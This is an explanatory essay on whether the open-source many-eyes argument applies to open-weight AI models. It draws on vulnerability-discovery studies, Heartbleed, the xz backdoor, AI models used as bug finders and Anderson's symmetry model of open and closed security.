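# The many-eyes argument: does open release make AI models safer, as it is said to do for software?

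## What the argument says about software and about AI models

The many-eyes argument is the claim that open release makes a system safer because many independent people can find and fix its flaws. Programmers developed it in the 1990s to explain why software that anyone could read and change seemed to work so well. Technology companies and foundations now use it to defend the public release of AI models and to argue against letting a few companies keep all advanced AI to themselves.

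### Source code, vulnerabilities and patches

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a programming language that other programmers can read. Another program translates the source code into instructions for the machine, and companies that sell software commonly ship only the translation. Their customers can run the product but cannot easily see how it works. Open-source software comes with its source code. *Increased security through open source* (2008) defines it as software whose code users may inspect, use, modify and redistribute, regardless of its price or how its developers organise their work.

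Any large program contains mistakes, or bugs. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to make the software do something it should not, such as revealing one person's password to another. A patch is a change that removes the vulnerability. Maintainers need to write a patch only once, but it protects only the copies on which somebody installs it. Its effect therefore depends on patch uptake, the share of copies in use that have received the patch after a given time.

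### Linus's law

The argument's slogan, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", was coined by the American programmer Eric Raymond in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. He called it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the operating system Linux and let several thousand volunteers work on it over the internet. The cathedral is the older style of development, in which a small, dedicated group examines a program for months before anyone else sees it. The bazaar is Torvalds's style, with frequent releases and contributions from anyone.

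In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond puts it at greater length, saying that with enough co-developers and beta-testers (people who try out unfinished versions), "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". So a bug is "shallow" if at least one person finds it easy. A bug that would take one programmer weeks may be obvious to another who knows that part of the system.

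Much of this effect comes from variety among users. Each runs the program a little differently and brings different tools and habits of thought, so having more users makes it more likely that one of them is well placed to find a given bug. As an illustration (not Raymond's), suppose each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of spotting a certain flaw. The chance that at least one of *n* reviewers spots it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten reviewers and 95% for three hundred. Here *n* includes only people who really look, and they must differ enough not to miss the same things.

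Raymond also thought that a project could add debuggers with little extra coordination or, as he put it, that "debugging is parallelizable". People who build something together have to coordinate with each other, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the team's size, so a hundred people make 4,950 pairs. A hundred debuggers need only a hundred links, because each deals only with whoever coordinates the project. Contributors also select themselves, since people rarely submit a plausible fix for software they have not used and studied.

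Torvalds told Raymond that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge. Raymond accepted the correction but maintained that both steps tend to happen quickly.

His evidence was Linux, which ran for months or years without a crash, and fetchmail, an email program that he had managed in the bazaar style as a test. Both are evidence of reliability, but security also depends on how software holds up against attackers. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, writes that open-source advocates often argue that users and experts can search published code for vulnerabilities. Attackers can search it too, and someone who finds a vulnerability may prefer to keep it quiet and use it, whereas someone who finds an ordinary bug usually wants it fixed.

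### Kerckhoffs's principle is a different claim

Anderson notes that cryptography has an older, related idea, which is easy to confuse with this one. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing on military ciphers, required that a cipher system not need to be secret and that it cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Only the key, which users can change, has to stay secret.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy already knows how their system works. This doesn't imply that anyone should publish the design, let alone that publication will improve it. A cipher that meets the requirement is just as secure if its design is kept secret, and publishing one that fails it helps only if somebody reads the design, notices the weakness and repairs it. The many-eyes argument is a prediction that people will do this.

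In May 2004 thieves stole and published source code for the software that runs Cisco's internet routers. In a commentary, *If only Cisco code had been open source*, Raymond argued that customers of a closed product have no firm basis for believing that it would survive such exposure, while open source "keeps you honest". He concluded that customers should "never trust closed source". This gives customers a reason to want to see the code, because it concerns what they can know about a system's security. It doesn't show that openness makes the system more secure, since a system can be open to inspection for years without anyone improving it.

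### Weights, services and degrees of openness

In this debate, an AI model is mainly a very large collection of numbers called weights, which determine how the model behaves. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples until the model's output is good enough; nobody writes them by hand. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost.

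With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and users send requests to the developer's service over the internet. The developer can therefore filter requests, cut off a customer, or replace the model for everyone at once. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The deployer, meaning the person or organisation that runs the model, then makes those decisions, and requests don't have to go through the developer.

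Open weights are not the same as open source, however. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, divides a model into three parts in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026): its training data, its weights, and the code that prepares the data and runs the training. Developers of closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude publish none of these, while developers of open-weight models publish only the weights. A fully open model, or "Open Source AI" in the Initiative's sense, must also include the code and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built that data.

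The Initiative's test is whether people can use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. Weights alone meet part of this test, because people can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it on private data. But they cannot fully inspect why it gave a certain answer, or whether to trust that answer, without the code and the data. The Initiative's example of what more openness allows is Olmo, a fully open language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and used saved intermediate versions of the model to track how it memorised or forgot that information, which they could not have done with the finished weights alone.

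So the closest counterpart of open-source software is a fully open model, but most of the current argument is about open-weight models. The difference is easy to miss because many people, including Mark Zuckerberg, call both kinds "open source".

### The argument in its advocates' words

Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the best-known early case for open AI models in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He published it alongside Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight models, and began by describing how Linux had overtaken closed versions of the Unix operating system. On safety, he distinguished between unintended and intended harm. He applied the many-eyes argument to unintended harm almost as it is made for software, saying that more people can scrutinise an open system and that open-source software had been more secure for that reason. For malicious users,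 he argued instead that if everyone has models of similar strength, governments and large institutions with more computing power can keep smaller bad actors in check.

A year later Zuckerberg qualified this view, writing that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (2025). In August 2026 he promoted open release again, with a 6,500-word essay and an open model, Muse Glimmer, that can run on a personal computer. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026), he was now more concerned about power than bugs, and warned against a select few companies, institutions or governments controlling advanced AI.

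By then a much larger group had taken up the case. In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and policymakers in Washington began to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI. The group's open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed on 24 July. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) links it to a report that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit the use of such models. As Shepard points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026), the signatories mention neither China nor Moonshot. They appeal to American competitiveness throughout.

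The letter had 25 signatories on the first day, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). OpenAI and Google, whose models are mostly closed, joined over the following weekend. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he thought the opposite of the letter's security claims was at least as likely to be true, as Forlini reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), both sides have money at stake, because Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, while Anthropic and OpenAI make their money by selling access to models that only they hold.

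The letter opens with the economic benefits of open weights, then concedes that they "carry real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control weights once they are released, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It does not consider prohibition the right response. It argues that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable strength, and that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. A broad community can also examine how the models behave, develop safeguards (measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm) and improve the models over time. The letter then cites the software precedent, fairly cautiously, saying that open-source software showed that transparency "can be more secure than obscurity" and that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models.

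A related argument concerns concentration. If society depends on a handful of closed models, each becomes a single point of failure controlled by one provider, and outsiders may be unable to detect when it fails. The signatories use the many-eyes argument to answer the reply that a few careful companies would at least be safe custodians. But the two arguments are distinct. Someone could doubt that outsiders will ever fix much in an AI model and still not want three companies to own the technology. Having many competing closed models would reduce concentration but still give outsiders no weights to examine.

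Three days after the letter, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many of the largest open-source projects, published *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). The statement repeats much of the letter but makes stronger claims about the software precedent: transparency has "repeatedly proven" more secure than obscurity, and open source earned its place in the economy by being "observable". The Foundation also announced that it was joining the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia had launched to develop tools for securing AI software, and cited the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which had used open models to analyse an attack on its own systems. Still, the Foundation grants that "openness alone does not guarantee trust". Its list of what made open-source software more secure goes beyond the number of people inspecting the code, and includes shared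 tools, common standards and coordinated handling of vulnerabilities as well as a broad community of defenders.

### The premises

Neither Raymond nor the signatories set the argument out step by step. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. Competent people look. Enough people with the right skills examine the system after its release, as opposed to merely using it.
2. They find the flaws, including the dangerous ones, and soon enough to matter.
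3. Someone fixes the flaws. Those who find them tell somebody able to make a repair, and the repair works.
4. The fixes reach the copies in use.
5. Defenders gain more than attackers. Openness helps the people protecting the system, and those it could harm, more than it helps the people who would exploit or misuse it.

The first four form a chain, because a flaw stops doing harm only after it has passed every step. If each step succeeded for 80% of the flaws that reached it, the whole chain would remove only about 41% of flaws from the copies in use (0.8⁴). All five also depend on a comparison with closed release. A closed product is examined by its developer's staff and any testers the developer hires, so openness has to do better than that.

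To apply the conclusion to AI, advocates need one more premise, that AI models resemble software in these respects. In the letter, the words "just as" express this premise. It holds only if outsiders can recognise a model's flaws from what its developer has published, someone can remove those flaws as a maintainer removes a vulnerability, and the people running copies want the repaired version.

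## Whether people look at open code and find its flaws

The first two premises can fail separately. A flaw may survive because nobody competent read the code, or because everyone who read it missed the flaw. Open-source software is good for testing both premises because its projects keep public records of who changed each file, who reported each vulnerability and when somebody fixed it.

### How many reviewers are enough

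Raymond never said how many reviewers are "enough", and the number depends on how hard the flaw is to spot. If each of *n* independent reviewers has probability *p* of spotting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a hundred reviewers, the chance that at least one finds a flaw is about 63% if each has a probability *p* of 0.01 of finding it, and about 1% if *p* is 0.0001. At the lower probability, a 95% chance of discovery takes roughly 30,000 reviewers instead of 300. Linus's law is therefore trivially true, since for any *p* above zero, enough reviewers will make discovery nearly certain. Its practical importance depends on whether a real project ever gets that many.

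For vulnerabilities, *p* is often small. Users run into ordinary bugs by using the program, but a vulnerability may appear only when someone supplies input that no honest user would send. The two kinds of mistake also tend to occur in different places. Felivel Camilo, Andrew Meneely and Meiyappan Nagappan compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. According to the abstract in the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Publications* list, they found only a weak association between bugs reported before a release and vulnerabilities found after it. The files with the most bugs per line were not the files with the most vulnerabilities per line. A project can therefore have thousands of users reporting crashes but very few people looking for security holes.

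The formula also assumes that reviewers are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose half of a program's flaws lie in code that nobody opens, and each reviewer has a 2% chance of spotting any given flaw in the other half. The average *p* is still 1%, but a hundred reviewers now find about 43% of the flaws instead of 63%, and a million would find only half.

Reviewers can neglect the same code for several reasons. They may have learned the same techniques and use the same tools. They may also want the same rewards. *Increasing software security through open source or closed source development?* cites an argument by Viega that most people who review code do not explicitly look for vulnerabilities, and that those who do prefer ones that are easy to detect and good for their reputation. Each reviewer may also assume that somebody else has already checked. The technology journalist Larry Seltzer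 suspected that publishing source code leads some developers and researchers to test it less thoroughly than they would a closed product. If he is right, openness can reduce the number of people who examine the code carefully.

### Who does the looking

*Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues, 2021) gives a fairly good count of who reports vulnerabilities in four large projects: the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), Mozilla's programs, the Apache web server and the interpreter for the programming language PHP. It identifies 2,193 reporters, some of them organisations, credited with 4,756 vulnerabilities.

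That is many people, but few compared with the millions who use these programs. About 20% of the reporters supplied about 80% of the reports. Around half of all reports came from people who acknowledged an affiliation, such as an employer. Yet newcomers made a significant share of the reports every year in all four projects, and most reporters did not belong to the organisation behind the software. The authors conclude that projects need both their dedicated bug hunters and the many people who report only one or two flaws.

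This supports the first premise for some of the most widely used open-source software in the world. The authors chose these projects partly because they were popular and had many reported vulnerabilities, so we can infer little from the count about a small library that one volunteer maintains, even if millions of machines depend on it. The count also excludes people who looked and found nothing, and people who found a flaw but didn't report it.

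### Glass's objection

Robert Glass listed Linus's law among the fallacies in his 2003 book *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering*. He argued that nobody had produced evidence for it and that research on code inspection was evidence against it. In that research, the useful number of reviewers was between two and four, and further reviewers found new bugs at a much lower rate. Petersen, in *Book Reviews Section*, stresses that Glass did not suggest that open source was better or worse than the alternative.

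Glass's second complaint is less damaging than it looks, because the detection formula also predicts diminishing returns for easy bugs. If a careful reviewer has a 50% chance of catching a bug, two reviewers catch it 75% of the time and four catch it 94% of the time, so a fifth adds little. For a flaw with a *p* of 0.0001, the hundredth reviewer adds almost as much as the first. A small inspection team may be the best way to remove common mistakes and still have little chance of finding rare ones. Glass's complaint about evidence was fair in 2003, and no one seriously tested the law on vulnerabilities until a few years later.

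### Whether more people find more flaws

Bug bounty programmes, in which an organisation pays outsiders for each vulnerability they report, offer the most favourable evidence. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on the HackerOne platform and found that the number of rewarded bugs grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10. Doubling the researchers would therefore slightly more than double the bugs, so the sample showed no sign of Glass's ceiling.

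Within a programme, each researcher found only a limited number of bugs. The first few came fairly easily, but the chance of finding more fell faster than the rewards rose, so researchers did better by moving to another programme. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for a theory that each person brings a particular combination of skills and habits, and finds little more after exhausting what it can uncover. They therefore advise recruiting new people rather than trying harder to keep those who have already done well. The theory is very close to Raymond's view of the variety of users.

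The study is an imperfect test of the many-eyes argument. Many of the programmes cover commercial services, such as Twitter, and outsiders can probe a running website without seeing its source code. The study therefore shows the value of inviting many people to attack a system, which a company can do without releasing its code. The correlation may also arise because programmes with more bugs or better rewards attract more researchers. Because the data consist of rewards paid, they do not show how many people searched and found nothing.

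Discoveries peaked in the weeks after a programme opened and then declined, and each new programme drew reports away from existing ones. Even when people are paid to look for flaws, fewer of them examine a system that has been around for a while.

Meneely and Laurie Williams reported a result less favorable to Linus's law in *Secure open source collaboration* (2009), a study of the Linux kernel in version 4 of Red Hat's operating system. They used the project's records to count how many developers had changed each file and checked which files turned out to have vulnerabilities. According to the abstract listed by RIT, files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to have a vulnerability than the rest.

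*Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Meneely's 2011 dissertation, gives a later and clearer account of the design and adds vulnerabilities reported up to February 2010. It covers 10,454 files that 557 developers changed over 16 months. Only 284 files, about 3%, had a known vulnerability. Vulnerable files had an average of 5.0 developers, compared with 2.2 for the others. Among files with nine or more developers, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of files with fewer. But files with nine or more developers made up only 9.5% of the vulnerable ones, which works out at about 27 vulnerable files out of some 60, so the large difference in rates rests on a small part of the kernel.

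The study counted people who changed a file, and each change is a chance to introduce a mistake as well as to notice one, so the result doesn't show that more eyes make code less secure. Files that many people change also tend to be changed often. Vulnerable files had received 14.2 changes on average, and the others 4.0. Files that change often may also attract more vulnerability hunters, who then find more. Meneely calls the remaining files "neutral" instead of secure because they may have vulnerabilities that nobody has reported.

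Meneely and Williams also found that files on which otherwise separate groups of developers had worked were more likely to be vulnerable. They count this in favour of Linus's law, reasoning that the groups had not pooled their different perspectives. In 2010 they repeated the study on newer data from the kernel, and on PHP and Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. In all three projects, files changed by six or more developers were at least four times more likely to have a vulnerability, so the association between the number of developers and vulnerability is robust, whatever its cause.

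Raymond's claim was about people who examine code, and a 2014 study by Meneely and seven colleagues comes closer to it because they counted reviewers. They analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in Chromium. Again, files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size. This does not show that the extra reviewers did harm, because a project may assign more reviewers to difficult code. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. Raising *p* by finding reviewers with security experience seems to have helped more than raising *n* by adding reviewers.

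The law has better support for ordinary bugs. In 2020 Idan Amit and Dror Feitelson compared popular and less popular projects from the same organisations and found that bug fixes made up a larger share of the changes in the popular ones. Among Google's projects, the share was 27% higher. They infer that more users find more bugs, since Google is unlikely to lower its standards for its most popular software. The measure doesn't separate vulnerabilities from other bugs.

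### How long flaws stay in the code

If enough people look for flaws and find them, the number of old flaws should fall. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), doubted that it did. From his data, he could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a piece of software at a constant rate for years. If so, there are so many flaws that finding and fixing one hardly reduces what is left for an attacker to find, and the effort adds little security.

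Ozment and Schechter answered him in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with a deliberately favourable case: OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers have long put security first and had already audited the code extensively. The study started from the version released in May 1998 and covered seven and a half years and fourteen further versions. Ozment and Schechter used the project's records to trace each of 140 reported vulnerabilities to the version that introduced it.

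Of those vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) had been in the code from the start, mainly because 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since 1998. Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. About two-thirds of the original vulnerabilities had been found by the end of the period, according to a model fitted to the data.

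So OpenBSD improved with age, but slowly. Half of the original vulnerabilities that people reported were found at least 2.6 years after the 1998 release, and some had been in the code since before then. If the model is right, about 40 of the original vulnerabilities remained after seven and a half years of attention from an unusually careful team. Ozment and Schechter also point out that nobody recorded how many people were searching or how skilled they were. Reports could have fallen because there were fewer flaws left, or because people had lost interest. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of data on the browser Firefox. They found that both became less vulnerable with time, but not that today's developers necessarily write more secure code.

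A much larger study gives a sense of the delay in other projects. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects. For each they estimated the time between the change that introduced the flaw and the change that fixed it. The average was about four years, with large differences between projects:

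| Project | What it is | Average life (years) | Median life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Browser | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Firefox | Browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | Core of an operating system | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption library | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP | Programming language | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Tcpdump | Network analysis tool | 8.7 | 8.9 |

Finding the exact change that introduced a flaw takes a lot of work, so the researchers estimated most dates with an automatic method. They checked it against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was known. The estimate for a single flaw was often wrong by years, but the errors largely cancelled out over many flaws, so the researchers report only averages over at least 20 flaws. Like every study of this kind, theirs could include only flaws that somebody eventually found, so the true average time a flaw stays in the code is probably longer.

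The lifetimes follow an exponential distribution fairly closely, which implies that people found and fixed about 22% of the remaining flaws in the data each year, however long those flaws had been there. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the crowd steadily works through a program's flaws until none are left. The average age of the flaws fixed in a given year also rose by about 43 days a year, so the delay was not shrinking.

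Alexopoulos and colleagues found it more plausible that projects introduce flaws at least as fast as they fix them while the code as a whole gets older. They thought a more optimistic explanation, that developers now introduce fewer flaws and are catching up on the old ones, was unlikely because the shape of the distribution should then have changed and it hadn't. However, vulnerable code tends to be younger when fixed than the project's code is on average, and in some projects, such as Chromium, the gap is growing, which they take as a possible sign of maturity.

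*The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports a somewhat shorter delay, with half of the vulnerabilities in its sample unfixed for more than a year. Either way, people do find flaws in open code, but an attacker searching the same code typically has a year or more, often several, to find them first.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. At the end of 2011, its developers accepted code from a German doctoral student that let two computers check that their connection was still open. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends it back. The code never checked that the stated length was correct. Anyone could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, which might include passwords or the secret keys that protected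 the site.

OpenSSL released the flawed code in March 2012, and the flaw remained for two years. In the spring of 2014, Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently. OpenSSL published a fix on 7 April, when about half a million trusted web servers were exposed.

Critics treated Heartbleed as a refutation of Linus's law, since the code was public and very important and the mistake was of a familiar kind. More specifically, it showed that even important public code can have very few reviewers. OpenSSL had one full-time developer, a few volunteers and about $2,000 a year in donations. Two separate groups found the flaw within weeks of each other once they examined that part of the library closely, so it can't have been especially hard for an expert to see. Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation, later said of the big open-source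 vulnerabilities of that year that "the eyeballs weren't really looking".

Only one of the two discoveries depended on open code. Mehta was reading OpenSSL's source, while Codenomicon was improving a product that tests software by sending it malformed messages, a method that also works on closed programs. Two years was not long for OpenSSL, where the average in the figures above is about seven.

Within weeks, a group of large technology companies promised several million dollars for neglected open-source projects through the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a new fund at the Linux Foundation. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. These companies had relied on OpenSSL for years and, because it was open, could have read or funded it at any time, but they started only after a disaster.

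### The xz backdoor

Unlike Heartbleed, an honest mistake that went unnoticed, the xz backdoor of 2024 was a deliberate attack on how open projects accept help. Almost every Linux system includes xz, a file compression program that Lasse Collin maintained alone and unpaid for years.

In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful patches. The following year, other accounts that hardly anyone had seen before complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed him to hand over some control. He replied that it was a hobby project and that he had been struggling with his mental health. By early 2023 Tan could change the code and publish releases. Nobody has established who Tan was, but many experts suspected a government because the operation was carried out so patiently.

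Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, hiding most of it in files that looked like damaged archives and were supposedly there to test how xz handled corrupted data. The instructions that unpacked it and built it into the program appeared only in the release package that distributors downloaded, not in the public repository where people would normally read the code. On several versions of Linux, the backdoor interfered with the program that handles secure remote logins, so that anyone with a particular secret key could run commands on the machine without logging in.

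Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, was measuring its performance on a test version of Debian, a widely used edition of Linux. He noticed that failed remote logins were using a surprising amount of processing power and taking about half a second longer than they should. He also remembered odd warnings a memory-checking tool had given a few weeks earlier. He traced both to xz, found the hidden instructions and published his analysis on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first infected release. By then the backdoor had reached test and fast-moving versions of Linux, but not the stable versions that run most servers.

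Supporters of open source can reasonably count this as a success. Freund had no special access to xz, yet he could trace the delay from one program into another and find its cause. After he published his findings, other people analyzed the backdoor within days. In a closed product, he could have noticed the delay and complained to the vendor, but finding the cause would have been much harder. He also fits Raymond's account of why variety among users helps, because he ran the software in an unusual way and cared about a half-second delay.

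But nobody caught the backdoor by reading the code, which is where many eyes should have stopped it. Tan had designed the attack to make *p* as small as possible for anyone who reviewed the repository. Freund stressed how many coincidences it took for him to find it. A slightly faster backdoor might have reached the stable versions of Linux. Tan also got in because the project was open. Anyone could contribute, and one exhausted maintainer had to decide whom to trust. A closed company can also hire a spy, but it usually knows its employees' names.

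### AI models as reviewers

Both cases involved a shortage of skilled people willing to read dull code. Since 2025, language models have begun to ease this shortage. They can read source code, suggest where a flaw might be, write an input to trigger it and run the program to test the input.

In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a two-year competition for automated systems of this kind. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. In early 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for vulnerabilities for two weeks and reported 22 that Mozilla confirmed, 14 of them of high severity. According to the study cited above, a large and loyal group of people had long been reporting vulnerabilities in Firefox.

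In April 2026 Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company limited access to a group of technology firms and maintainers of important software, under the name Project Glasswing, and gave them up to $100 million in usage credits.

Its best-known find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. That flaw was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, so it was one of the remaining flaws that their data could not show. Another find was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it.

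Anthropic's figure of thousands calls for some caution, because the company built the model and most of the findings were not public, since publishing an unpatched vulnerability helps attackers. At the time of the announcement, human experts had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The larger total depends on the rest being of similar quality. Less than 1% of the flaws had been patched. Mozilla supplied firmer evidence later that month, when it said a new version of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified.

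The OpenBSD search also shows that a project can now buy a large *n* in the detection formula. Anthropic ran the model on the code about a thousand times, for less than $20,000, and found several dozen other problems. The runs are far from independent, because copies of one model miss the same kinds of flaws, but this model evidently misses different kinds than the people who had audited OpenBSD for decades.

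These discoveries may mean that Linus's law was never true, which is roughly the view of a 2026 post on the security blog Open Source Security. People who use language models to hunt for vulnerabilities told the blogger that they found some in every project they examined, large or small, even with weaker models. He concludes that hardly anyone had been looking. If open code had received the scrutiny its advocates assumed, the models would have found less. His evidence is these conversations and a few small tests, but the ages of the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg support the same conclusion, as do the flaw lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured.

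The other reading is that this is an example of the law working. Raymond's argument depends on newcomers who examine the code and find its flaws, and Anthropic did so with a new method. Neither Anthropic nor anyone else with a capable model needed OpenBSD's permission to examine its code.

These readings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different times. The first is right that for up to 27 years, open code protected its users from these flaws no better than closed code would have, and nobody knows whether an attacker found any of them earlier. The second is right that publication gave everyone the chance to find them. But that chance is worth much less than the slogan implies if it takes decades to produce results, and in this case it did so when a well-funded company chose to pay for the search. Whether defenders or attackers gain more from the same ability is a separate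 question that depends on who uses it first.

The many-eyes argument also depends on whether anyone can handle the reports that come in. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a small program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, was among the first to complain about worthless AI-generated reports. In the summer of 2025 he estimated that these made up about a fifth of the vulnerability reports he received, and that only about 5% of that year's reports had described a real vulnerability. Each false report still took volunteers hours to refute. In January 2026 curl stopped paying bounties, to remove the incentive to send false ones.

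Within months, according to the blog Open Source Security, curl was receiving many good reports written with the help of language models, and Stenberg had described the situation as "High-Quality Chaos". Genuine reports are more useful but in some ways more work, because a maintainer cannot throw them away. The maintainer has to agree on a plan with the person who found the flaw, write the patch, warn other projects that use the code, and publish an advisory at the same time as the new version. The blog argues that these tasks have always taken far more effort than finding the flaw. It describes three choices for a volunteer who receives a thousand such reports, and predicts that many will choose the last: give up the enjoyable parts of the work to do nothing but handle reports, ignore them, or quit.

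## Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers

Attackers can read published source code too. If they gain more from it than defenders do, a project could find and fix more flaws after opening its code and still suffer more break-ins. The fifth premise is that this doesn't happen.

### Anderson's symmetry result

The usual starting point is Anderson's mathematical argument, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), that openness makes no difference.

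If an hour of testing has a chance *r* of revealing a particular flaw in a program, the flaw survives *t* hours of testing with probability e^(−*rt*). If it survives, an attacker who searches in the same way has a chance *r* of finding it in the next hour, so the flaw adds *r* × e^(−*rt*) to the rate at which attackers find flaws. Flaws with a large *r* add almost nothing, because testers have already removed them. Flaws with a tiny *r* add very little, because hardly anyone will ever find them. Most of the danger comes from flaws with an *r* of around 1/*t*, which were just hard enough to find that the testing so far could have missed them.

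The total depends on how many flaws there are at each level of difficulty. Drawing on earlier work with Brady and Ball, Anderson argues that in a large, well-tested program the density of flaws at *r* is about K/*r*, where K is a constant that reflects the quality of the original code. This means that about as many flaws take between 100 and 1,000 hours to find as take between 1,000 and 10,000. Adding up their contributions gives

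∫ *r* × (K/*r*) × e^(−*rt*) d*r* = K/*t*.

So twice as much testing halves the rate at which attackers find flaws.

Now suppose the owner closes the system, and every flaw takes L times as long to find without the source code. Testers who work for *t* hours find only as many flaws as they would have found in *t*/L hours with the code, so more flaws remain. An attacker with the code would find those flaws at a rate of L × K/*t*. Without the code, the attacker also works L times more slowly, so the rate is (L × K/*t*)/L = K/*t*, the same as for the open system.

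For example, let K be 10 and let testers spend 10,000 hours on the program. If it is open, attackers find a flaw about once every 1,000 hours. If it is closed and L is 5, the testing is worth only 2,000 hours, and an attacker with the source code would need just 200 hours per flaw. Without the code the attacker needs five times as long, which is 1,000 hours again. (Anderson cites an estimate that L lies between 3 and 5 for mature systems.)

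With the same numbers, attackers need 5,000 hours per flaw if only the testers have the code. Companies that sell closed software aim for this advantage by having their own staff test the source before release. Anderson thought this would make little difference in the long run, because tens of thousands of outside users soon do far more testing than a few dozen employees, even if L is as high as 100. The opposite happens when a company publishes code it has kept closed for years, or when thieves publish it, as they did with Cisco's. Attackers then need only 200 hours per flaw until testers have caught up.

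Anderson's proof that open and closed systems are equally secure assumes that there are many flaws, that they are independent of each other, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one immediately. He did not conclude that the two are equally secure in practice. He compared the proof to a theorem in economics that, under ideal conditions, every well-behaved type of auction raises the same revenue. Real auctions differ enormously, and economists use the theorem to work out which conditions to examine.

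### What breaks the symmetry

The result depends on testers removing the flaws that attackers would otherwise find. Anderson describes an extreme case in which they can't remove enough of them. A program has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one, and will find one in about a thousand hours. The defender has to find nearly all of them, but a million hours of work will remove only about a thousand, or 0.1%, so the next attacker will still need about a thousand hours.

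Anderson uses this case to show that having many rare flaws favours attack over defence, but it also affects the choice between open and closed code. If L is 5, closing the program raises the time an attacker needs from 1,000 hours to 5,000. The owner loses most of the benefit of testing, but that benefit was already very small. So secrecy works best for software with too many flaws to find and fix.

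Slow repairs also upset the balance, because attackers can still use a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed. Anderson reports that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems, on average, the eighth time customers reported them. His team gave another vendor nine months' notice of a flaw, and the vendor spent all nine months arguing about which department was to blame. He also notes that most network attacks at the time used vulnerabilities that already had patches.

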